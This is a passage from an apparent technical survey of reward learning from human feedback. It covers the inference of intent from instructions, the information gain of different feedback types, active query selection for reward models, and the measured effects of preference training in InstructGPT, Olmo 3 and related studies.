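When a person gives an instruction, the option set is everything they could have said, and considering it keeps the learner from reading the instruction too literally. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Suppose the learner thinks the owner is equally likely to want it to stand still or to cross by a bridge, and that the wanted behaviour has reward 2 and the other 0. The owner could have said "stand still" or "do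 not go into the water". The water instruction fits both behaviours, so its average reward is 1 whichever one the owner wants. An owner who wants the bridge picks the water instruction 73% of the time, because "stand still" has reward 0 for them, while an owner who wants stillness picks it 27% of the time. Hearing the water instruction therefore raises the probability that the owner wants the bridge from 50% to 73%, whereas a literal reading would leave it at 50%. Rational speech acts, linguists' standard model of this kind of inference, is mathematically the same.

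The last row of the table covers information that nobody meant to give. If a carpet on the shortest route is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and a robot can infer that it should do the same.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

Because every kind of feedback has a probability under every reward function, a learner can estimate how informative each kind would be before asking for it. Jeon and colleagues have the learner request the kind with the highest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the reward function and the person's next choice, given the learner's current beliefs.

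In the four-behaviour example, a demonstration gives 0.68 bits of information on average and a comparison gives 0.24. If earlier feedback has ruled out C and D and left A and B equally likely, a comparison of A with B gives 0.47 bits and a demonstration only 0.38. The demonstration gives less because the owner will sometimes demonstrate C or D by mistake, which does not help to separate A from B. If a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison, the comparison gives slightly more information per minute even before C and D are ruled out.

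Jeon and colleagues found the same order in a simulation. Their learner had to work out the value that a reward function gave to each colour in a grid of coloured squares. It could ask for ten pieces of feedback from a simulated teacher who never made mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but led to a more precise answer. A learner that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. Because the teacher was perfect, the program could discard every reward function that contradicted the feedback, and it chose the question expected to discard the most. The result therefore illustrates the principle but does not test the information-gain formula on people, who make mistakes.

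Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why the most informative kind of feedback changes with the amount given. After five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions and off-switch presses left the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, and the team proves that in this case they are always more informative than demonstrations, corrections and off-switch presses. A demonstration shows that one path is better than every other path from the same starting point, so each one can rule out many reward functions. But comparisons can show which of two bad paths is worse and how paths from different starting points compare, which even unlimited demonstrations cannot.

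The choice of questions can matter more than the kind of feedback. In one of the team's simulated worlds, where the main danger was lava, the robot learned more from off-switch presses than from comparisons between randomly chosen paths. The simulated teacher pressed the switch just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. When an algorithm picked the questions carefully, every kind of feedback led to almost perfect behaviour.

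Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between two such groups. They trained reward models on 10,000 items of each kind in ten environments, mostly simulated walking robots and motorway driving. Several kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two based on descriptions generally did best and were less affected when the team added errors. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than the average kind in another, so combining kinds did not reliably help.

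The experiment is good evidence that comparisons have no special technical advantage, but weak evidence about which kind of feedback to ask people for. The simulated descriptions were exact averages of the true reward over thousands of groups, which no annotator could supply. The experiment also compared the kinds of feedback using equal numbers of items, not equal amounts of human time.

### Feedback that comes with reasons

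A comparison carries more information if the person also explains it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to compare imaginary mushrooms that differed in colour, shape, weight and three other features. People could also compare the mushrooms feature by feature and describe which features had mattered to their overall choice. The program assumed that any feature the person left out was irrelevant. It could then create a new training example by swapping, say, the two mushrooms' weights and keeping the same answer. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and only colour matters, one answer yields 31 further examples.

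The reward models became accurate with fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. In a study with 36 participants, people who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew exactly which features counted, because the researchers had given them a scoring rule. People judging by their own taste may not know, and forgetting a reason would produce many wrong examples at once. The method also assumes that people judge things by adding up their features, but Peng and colleagues note that someone might prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce as such.

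Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured the human time required. Their task was a driving game in which the car should cover as much track as possible without straying onto the grass. A person compared pairs of short clips, marking whether each was safe and, only if both were, choosing the better one. When only one clip was safe, its training target was a 100% chance of being preferred. When both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 75%.

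These targets change how far apart the scores end up. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 75% is met when one clip scores about 1.1 points above the other. No finite gap meets a target of 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. A plain comparison can't show that leaving the road is a worse fault than taking a corner slowly. The person supplied the reason, but the researchers decided how much it counted when they chose the 75%.

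A query took 7.36 seconds on average without the safety questions and 7.88 with them, or about 62 and 66 minutes for 500 queries. With the questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass but also covered less track. The team also tried labelling single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, which took 1.66 seconds each. With 20 minutes or more of human time, comparisons gave considerably better driving than these labels.

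Even with reasons, the system was still vulnerable to mistakes in the answers. Its driving broke down once more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong, although the car still kept almost entirely off the grass after the team reversed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. One main annotator supplied the answers. A second labelled the same clips and disagreed on 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered and 23% of the others. The timings come from the same two people, so they may not hold for less practised annotators.

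For language models, the reason for a choice can be a critique that an AI judge writes before choosing between two answers. A judge trained only on people's choices can often be right by luck, because there are only two options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of the correct choices from several leading models came with a flawed critique. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct, but the human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

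Wang and colleagues changed how the judge is scored in training. A wrong choice scores 0 and a right one scores 1, with a bonus if the critique's main points match those of a person who judged the same pair. On new pairs, judges trained this way chose correctly more often than judges trained on choices alone. Another language model decides whether the two critiques match, and the team checked this step on 49 examples. The model they used was right 86% of the time when it could consult the human critique, but only 49% when it had to assess the judge's critique without it. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the human critique contained information this model could not produce itself.

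Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far written feedback could reduce the amount of grading needed from an expert. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the expert and gave each short story by a much smaller model a long written assessment and a score. With a reward model trained to reproduce the full assessments, the smaller model achieved about 80% of the possible improvement using up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than direct training on the expert's scores, and the full improvement using three times fewer. In a second task, writing plans for research experiments, ten times fewer gradings were enough for the full improvement. A reward model trained on the scores alone led to overoptimisation sooner. Putting the expert's advice in the reward model's instructions, without further training, achieved at most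 about 35% of the improvement. Written assessments would plausibly have the same advantage with human experts, but a person would be slower than Claude and probably less consistent over hundreds of stories.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations depend on the learner knowing which options the person had. Suppose the owner's remote control can steer the robot only along A or B, but the learner assumes that all four behaviours were available. When the owner demonstrates A, the learner raises the probability of A to 71%. The correct figure is 44%, because a demonstration limited to two behaviours is no more informative than a comparison. The learner also lowers the probabilities of C and D, although the owner had no chance to reject them. Similarly, a robot that treats an untouched off switch as approval will draw the wrong conclusion if its owner has left the house.

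*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a robot can be wrong about the options a person chose from, and reports that the effect on the robot's performance depends on the class. Some errors neither help nor harm performance on average.

The learner also assumes that people choose roughly by reward. If an owner demonstrated A only because it was the easiest path to steer, the learner would still become 71% sure that A is the good one. More such demonstrations would make the error worse, and after three the learner would be 99% sure. Jeon and colleagues suggest including the person's effort in the reward that they choose by, which would help if the developer knew how much effort each option took.

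Independence fails when several signals have a common cause. Two separate demonstrations of A would raise its probability to 95%, but if the second is a replay of the first, the probability should stay at 71%. Independence also fails when people can choose what kind of feedback to give. If an owner switches a robot off when they could have nudged it, that choice is also evidence about the nudges they rejected. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava. In one layout every possible correction led through lava, so the simulated person switched the robot off. A learner that took account of the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad, and behaved better in new layouts. But when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that made this inference behaved markedly worse than one that ignored the choice.

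Defenders of the approach can reply that a learner can estimate β and the options. One way to estimate β is to set people tasks where the right answer is known. In the four-behaviour example, a person with β at 1 earns an average of 1.42 points out of a possible 2, and a person choosing at random earns 0.5, so the learner can infer β from the average score. Without such tasks, choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, the same limit that Xing found for attention. This limit doesn't affect the ranking of behaviours if all the feedback is of one kind, but it matters when a learner combines kinds, because the β it assumes for each determines how much weight a push gets relative to a sentence.

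A learner can handle uncertainty about the options in the same way. If it assigns equal probability to the owner being able to demonstrate two behaviours or all four, a demonstration of A raises the probability of A to 53%, between the two earlier figures. Further demonstrations can help it infer which options were available. Suppose the owner gives 20, mostly of A and a few of B, and never shows C or D. With four options and β at 1, the chance of this would be below 2%. A more reliable owner would be less likely to show C or D, but would also have shown B less often. The most likely explanation is therefore that C and D were not available.

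Such estimates correct for random errors, but a learner can still mistake a consistent bias for reliability. The owner who always demonstrates the easiest path never seems to make an error, so a learner that estimates β from those demonstrations alone would rate this owner as exceptionally reliable.

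## How many labels are saved by choosing what to ask

Annotators usually judge examples that a developer picked more or less at random. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about. In principle, a few well-chosen queries can be as informative as thousands of random ones. The savings in practice depend on how often people answer wrongly and on what the developer wants the labels for.

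### Finding a boundary

Suppose a fruit grower ships a peach only if its softness, which a sensor measures from 0 to 1, is above some threshold. The grower can judge any peach but cannot name the threshold, and a program must find it to within 0.001. If the program asks about random peaches, spread evenly over the scale, only the answers for the softest rejected peach and the firmest accepted one matter. With 1,000 labels, these two peaches are about 0.002 apart on average, so the point halfway between them is accurate enough. The program therefore needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

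A program that chooses its queries can start with a peach at 0.5. If the grower rejects it, the threshold must be higher, so the program next asks about one at 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024 of the scale. Ten times more precision takes ten times as many labels when peaches are picked at random, but only three or four more labels when the program chooses them. The program needs softness readings for many peaches to choose from, but the sensor supplies those easily.

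Halving stops working when the grower considers a second measurement, such as redness. On a chart of softness against redness, the boundary is now a straight line. Imagine 100 peaches spaced evenly around a circle on this chart. A line can separate any one of them from the other 99. If the grower would accept at least 99 of the 100, the program may have to ask about every peach to find out whether there is a reject, because any peach it hasn't asked about could still be the one.

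Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, showed that a program can need far fewer queries if it may also ask which of two peaches is readier. If readiness is a weighted sum of softness and redness, it rises once and falls once around the circle. The program can therefore find the least ready peach with seven comparisons, by comparing neighbouring peaches and repeatedly halving the arc that contains the lowest point. It then needs only that peach's label to classify all 100.

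Their general algorithm for two measurements works in rounds. In each round, it asks for the labels of 30 random unlabelled points, then uses comparisons to find the accepted point and the rejected point closest to the boundary. The labels of all points inside two wedges with tips at these two points then follow from simple geometry. A round takes at most 60 queries and has at least a 50% chance of determining the labels of half the remaining points. On average, labelling a million peaches would take no more than about 2,400 queries.

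This guarantee no longer holds with three or more measurements. Kane and colleagues constructed sets of points for which many different boundaries give the same answer to every comparison, so the learner still has to ask for nearly all the labels.

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, avoided such cases by making assumptions about how the data are distributed. They considered examples with d measurements, a linear boundary that can lie anywhere, and a target error ε, the share of new examples that the learner may get wrong. For data spread evenly through a ball, they proved that a learner that chooses its queries but can ask only for labels needs at least on the order of

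(1/ε)^((d − 1)/(d + 1))

of them. The boundary might shave off a thin slice anywhere on the ball's surface, and the learner has to check the possible slices one by one. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 2.2 with two measurements, by 6.6 with ten, and by 9.6 with 100. Random labels multiply by ten, so the benefit of choosing almost vanishes when there are many measurements. Comparisons do not help much by themselves either. A learner that receives labels and comparisons for random examples still needs on the order of 1/ε examples.

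A learner that has both advantages needs only on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) × log(1/ε)

queries, ignoring smaller factors, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. A tenfold reduction in error now adds a fixed number of queries instead of multiplying the total.

The combination works because the threshold cancels out when the grower compares two peaches. The grower's label depends on that threshold as well as on the weights of softness and redness, so comparisons let the learner find the weights separately. The learner can then use the weights to place every peach on a single scale of readiness and find the threshold by halving, as in the case with one measurement.

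The proof assumes that the distribution is log-concave, as are the normal distribution and an even spread over any convex shape. Data that fall into separate clusters do not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that every answer is correct, and that the learner knows the distribution unless the data are already centred and scaled in a standard way. Under these assumptions, little improvement is possible, because even a learner that could ask any yes-or-no question would need on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries.

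Comparisons help even more if the learner must never make a mistake but may answer "I don't know". Hopkins and colleagues showed that if the learner can request only labels, and each example is described by ten measurements, cutting the share of "I don't know" answers to a tenth multiplies the minimum number of queries by more than 30,000. If it can also request comparisons, the number again grows only as a power of the logarithm of one over that share.

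In a different kind of comparison, a person says which of two labels suits one example better, such as whether a customer should wear a medium or a large shirt. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, proved that if the customers arrive at random, even a full ranking of the sizes for each one gives no improvement over the best size alone in the worst case. A learner that chooses its comparisons can do better by asking only about sizes that share a boundary. Ten sizes along a single chest measurement have nine boundaries, and finding each to one part in 1,000 takes about ten comparisons, or 90 in all. If the learner instead had to find the best of the ten sizes for each customer it asked about, each label would take nine comparisons, for a total of about 810.

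### Choosing pairs for a reward model

A reward model has far more than two inputs, and the people who judge its pairs make mistakes, most often on near-ties, which is where a halving strategy would concentrate its queries. As Xing's calculation showed, a pair that splits voters almost evenly can take hundreds of votes to settle. Noise therefore rules out the logarithmic savings for close pairs. A learner can still save queries by skipping questions whose answers it can already predict or whose answers would not change the model.

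*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label. The uncertainty rule, also called entropy sampling, picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. The maximum-difference rule does the opposite, picking the pairs with the largest gap between predicted scores.

Disagreement rules select pairs of answers on which several reward models, trained on the same answers, make different predictions. Suppose four models all give answer A a 50% chance of winning in one pair. In another pair, two models give A 90% and two give it 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the uncertainty rule treats the pairs alike. But only a label for the second pair would be evidence for some of the models over the others. The information a label is expected to give about which model is right equals the entropy of the average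 prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the predictions of several reward models varied most. On some tasks in their tests, this made learning worse than choosing pairs at random did.

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of answers pins down the weights in a model. Suppose that annotators like answers that cite sources, that each source is worth one point, and that the learner is trying to estimate this value. If two answers differ by x sources and the better one wins with probability p, the comparison contributes

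information = p × (1 − p) × x²

| Difference in sources | Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the value of a source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The uncertainty rule would choose the first row, where the verdict does not depend on sources, and the maximum-difference rule would choose the last, where the verdict is almost certain. The most informative comparisons lie in between. The learner could predict their results fairly well, but those results would change noticeably if a source were worth a little more or less. The learner does not know a source's true value, so it calculates p from its current estimate.

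With many features, each comparison contributes a matrix instead of a single number. The D-optimal rule, which comes from classical experimental design, picks the set of pairs for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the set leaves any feature untested, so the rule spreads its queries across features. To apply it to neural networks, Shen and colleagues used the inputs to the reward model's last layer as the features. They tested the rules with language models of two to eight billion parameters and used existing reward models in place of human judges. The reward model learned more from the same number of answers under two versions of the D-optimal rule than under the other rules, and the results varied less between runs.

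Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such rules still waste queries if the goal is to predict which answer in each pair people prefer. Suppose the learner estimates that A leads B by 3 points, give or take 2, and that C leads D by 0.1, give or take 0.5. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose A and B, although A is almost certainly ahead. Zhao and Jun subtract the estimated lead from the margin of error and ask about the pair with the largest result. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the learner asks about C and D.

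They also proved a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem. Its main term is

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of max (variance of the estimated lead / true lead²)

where the maximum is over all the pairs, and the learner makes it as small as possible by deciding how to divide its queries. Halving the lead in the hardest pair can therefore quadruple the number of labels. Zhao and Jun showed that no method that is reliable on every problem of this kind can improve on the main term by more than a factor that depends on the largest true lead. The complete bound has further terms and an unspecified constant, so it describes how the number of labels grows but cannot supply a budget.

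One of their examples shows where the saving comes from. There are d pairs, and an answer about one reveals nothing about the others. The true lead is 1 in every pair except the hardest, where it is a small number g. A rule based on the margin of error asks about every pair roughly equally often until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of d/g² labels. The new rule stops asking about each easy pair once it has settled it, and needs on the order of d + 1/g² labels. With 100 pairs and a lead of 0.1 in the hardest, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

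The algorithm with the general guarantee asks the annotators all its chosen queries a second time at the end, because its statistical proof does not allow queries that depended on earlier answers. The simple subtraction rule avoids the repetition, but its proof covers only the example above.

### Measured savings

Zhao and Jun tested the subtraction rule on a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, revealing people's recorded choices to the learner in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained this way predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other rules. A D-optimal rule did well at first and then improved slowly, while the uncertainty rule started slowly and nearly caught up. The advantage was smaller when the reward models had to pick the best of eight answers to a new prompt. The subtraction rule was then only slightly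 better than the D-optimal one, and some of its advantages over the other methods were within the range of chance. This is still stronger evidence than most in the field, because the choices came from people.

The largest comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), used a large language model from the Qwen family as the judge. The team had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers, and the judge scored both. The team then used these pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. They tested the policy on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat.

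Their two new rules are designed to select pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. One, double reversed Thompson sampling, gives each answer a random score from within its range of uncertainty and takes the highest-scoring answer, then draws new scores and takes the lowest-scoring one. The other, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer's lead over the other could plausibly be largest. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the method behind the UltraFeedback dataset, or by three older active rules. The table gives the gains over the untrained model when every rule had the full set of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the starting scores were 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model.

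| How the two answers were chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (double reversed Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
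| Largest plausible lead (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large model and small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The chat test accounts for much of the policy's gain. Without it, double reversed Thompson sampling still gained 0.083 on average, against 0.036 for random pairs. The saving in labels was only a third for reward models, compared with five sixths for the policy. Matching a reward model trained on the complete dataset without active selection took about 40,000 chosen pairs. Random pairs also did fairly well here, which suggests that variety matters more than large contrasts when training a reward model.

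The method in the last row produced the best policy without using a judge, which complicates the claim about saved labels. It always pairs a 32-billion-parameter model's answer with a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Evidently, much of what DPO needed here was a contrast between good and bad answers, which a developer can get without asking anyone. The judge's answers mattered more in other settings, since the same pairs gave a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

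The count of 5,000 to 10,000 pairs also leaves out the labels used to train the reward model that helped the selection rules estimate quality. Another group had already trained that model, and a developer in a specialised field might not have one. The judge agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of pairs can matter more than their number, but the size of the saving with human judges is still unknown.

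Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, reported an even larger reduction in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden scores and had a simulated judge compare them, with errors and ties more likely when the scores were close. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items whose predicted result is closest to even, an idea borrowed from chess tournaments that match players with similar results in each round. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, a saving of about 86%.

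A hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. A judge who never made mistakes would need at least 525 comparisons to sort the items. The simulation shows how inefficient random pairs are for ranking a fixed list. A reward model, however, must score answers that nobody has compared, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that their method does not replace such a model. Random pairs are also a fairly weak baseline, since Christiano and colleagues were already choosing pairs by disagreement in 2017.

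*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to open doors and windows. On a door-locking task, the system succeeded almost every time after 250 comparisons, while rival systems needed 1,000 or more. It chose pairs of clips for the judge to compare in which the arm moved a lot and in clearly different directions. Part of the gain came from a second change, which sent the robot to explore unfamiliar places similar to those in clips the judge had preferred. Each change helped on its own, but the two together worked best.

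Ni and colleagues wanted clips that people would find easy to compare. A learner may be very uncertain about two clips in which the arm hardly moves, but a person would struggle to choose between them. The experiment could not measure the benefit of easier comparisons because the judge was a script that read the simulator's true reward, which made every pair equally easy. In another test, making 10% of the answers wrong sharply reduced the robot's success, so easier questions could be valuable if they help real people make fewer mistakes.

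### When choosing is no better than chance

In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiment, all three of the older active rules trained a worse policy than random selection did. Double Thompson sampling was designed to find the best option while wasting few trials on bad ones, and the judge gave even its rejected answers an average of 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.86 for its preferred answers. For double reversed Thompson sampling, the averages were 1.97 and 4.75. A policy learns little from a rejected answer that is nearly as good as the preferred one, and the label on such a pair is more likely to be wrong.

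InfoMax failed for a different reason. It chose answers the learner was uncertain about, and these came mostly from small, old models, which sometimes answered well but often did not. Labeling these answers reduced the learner's uncertainty, but many of the pairs contained no good answer to learn from. The preferred answers averaged only 3.67, lower than with any other rule.

An uncertainty rule can also get stuck on one part of the problem. Zhao and Jun built an artificial example with 100 pairs, 60 with a clear winner and 40 near-ties that all tested almost the same combination of features. The uncertainty rule kept selecting the near-ties and left most other features unmeasured. After 10,048 labels, and still after 20,000, it could confidently predict far fewer of the pairs than any other method, including random selection. Random selection has the advantage of covering everything in proportion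 to how often it occurs.

Zhao and Jun favour close pairs and Melikidze and colleagues favour distant ones because the two teams wanted the labels for different purposes. A reward model that must get every pair right eventually has to learn to rank the close ones, and it soon stops learning from pairs with an obvious winner. A policy in DPO training needs clear examples of what to do and what to avoid, and it doesn't have to rank two excellent answers. A developer who collects one dataset for both purposes has to compromise. In the tests with 30 models, the new rules were a reasonably good compromise, because the random element or the allowance for uncertainty kept their pairs varied.

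Selection also helps little when the candidates are too alike. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the trained policy became substantially worse because the pool no longer contained pairs with a large contrast. The 15 smallest models worked better because they still differed a good deal in quality.

### Human time and computing time

Asking fewer questions saves human time only if each question takes about as long as before. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, tested this with a program that learned to classify words as positive or negative. An annotator could label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank all four and mark where the positive ones end. The team simulated the answers from people's recorded ratings, but timed real people on each kind of question. A label took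 4.4 seconds on average, a selection 6.5 and a ranking 17.3. The total human time is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions needed for 75% accuracy.

| Kind of query | Words chosen at random | Words chosen by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | more than 2,000 queries, over 145 minutes | 1,310 queries, 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | about 700 queries, 76 minutes | 468 queries, 51 minutes |
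| Rank four and mark the boundary | 315 queries, 91 minutes | 191 queries, 55 minutes |

When the learner chooses the words, ranking takes 85% fewer queries than labelling but only 42% less time. Picking one word out of four takes more than twice as many queries as ranking but slightly less time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore had the learner choose the question with the most expected information per second, which took more than 57% less time than active labelling. These totals assume that people rank words as reliably as the simulation does, and that they judge the learner's chosen words as quickly as random ones. The second assumption is doubtful for a rule that selects borderline cases.

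The value of the time saved depends on who is answering. In the driving game that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, a comparison took about 7.4 seconds. At that speed, reducing 60,000 comparisons to 10,000 saves about 100 hours, or $2,000 at $20 an hour. If each comparison instead took a specialist five minutes at $150 an hour, the same reduction would save more than 4,000 hours and about $625,000. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which a language model labels the easy cases and human annotators label only the hard ones.

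A developer has to weigh this saving against the extra computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* needs 30 answers to each prompt before it can choose two. For 10,000 prompts that means 300,000 answers, while random selection over 60,000 prompts needs only 120,000. The method therefore needs a sixth as many comparisons from the judge but two and a half times as many answers. A smaller pool of the five largest and five smallest models remained competitive with all 30 and would need 100,000 answers, fewer than random selection.

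Melikidze and colleagues generated and scored all the answers in advance to test many rules on the same material. The whole project, including failed and preliminary experiments, used about 200,000 hours of GPU time. A developer using one rule would need far less, but using more computing to collect fewer judgements is worthwhile only if judgements are expensive compared with computing.

Retraining the reward model between rounds can be quick. Shen and colleagues kept the language model fixed and retrained only a small network on top of it, which took a few minutes with 10,000 answers. Their D-optimal rules also worked better when they updated the model after every 125 answers than after every 1,000. Waiting for annotators may be a bigger obstacle than retraining. A developer can send 60,000 random pairs to hundreds of annotators on the same day, but an active learner has to collect one batch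 of answers before it can choose the next.

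## How much feedback improves accuracy and quality

Researchers use several measures of how much feedback improves a model. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a known correct answer. A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which judges choose one model's output over another's. Task success is the share of attempts that reach a goal, such as a robot getting a plug into its socket.

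These measures can disagree. An answer key does not depend on anyone's taste, but many everyday requests, such as wording an apology, have no key. Judges can compare two answers to any request, but *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that when answers contain many factual claims, judges may give the writing too much weight and the facts too little. Task success measures whether the user got the result they wanted, but it does not show why an attempt failed, and it depends on how hard the test conditions are.

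### The summarisation study and InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with models trained to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, which took annotators thousands of hours, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the policy with PPO. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters.

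A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, judges still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. The posters' summaries were a weak standard of comparison, since judges gave only 23% of them the top score of seven. The model got that score for 45% of its summaries when trained with feedback and 20% when trained without it. The largest improvement was in coverage of the important content. Judges also rated the summaries as more accurate, meaning that the post supported their claims.

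Comparing the summaries with a fixed reference would have missed much of this. ROUGE, a common automatic score, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. It agreed with the annotators on about 57% of pairs from the imitating models, but only about 50% of pairs from the model trained with feedback, which is no better than chance.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Increasing the comparisons eightfold, from 8,000 to 64,000, therefore raised accuracy by only about three points.

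InstructGPT had a broader task, following whatever instructions customers sent. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training on feedback. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of this margin arose because GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of answering it. When the team gave GPT-3 a prefix with examples of good answers, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. People also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, so training on comparisons had improved the answers beyond what demonstrations alone achieved.

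Factual accuracy improved too, but less evenly. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3.

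Other results were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it lost accuracy on some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, the team combined the reinforcement learning with the original text-prediction training. This reduced the losses on every affected benchmark and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, but it remained behind on translation and two reading tests.

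### Preference training in recent open models

By 2025, developers commonly combined supervised examples, preference training and rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program or comparing a result with the known answer. The reports on two openly documented model families include scores after each training stage.

In the clearest experiment, reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), developers started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on supervised examples, then added DPO preference training, reinforcement learning, or both.

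| Training added | Average of ten tests | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Preference training | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Both | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Preference training added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning 1.8, and the two together 4.0, so their contributions overlapped only slightly. Preference training helped most with programming and slightly harmed instruction following, where automatic checks helped most. The comparison does not fully separate preference feedback from automatic checks, because a language model judged responses to about a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning data. Each score comes from a single run. When the developers evaluated the same models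 repeatedly, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the test. If these variations are independent, the average of ten tests should vary by only about 0.2 points. The gains are much larger than that, although repeating the training could change the scores more.

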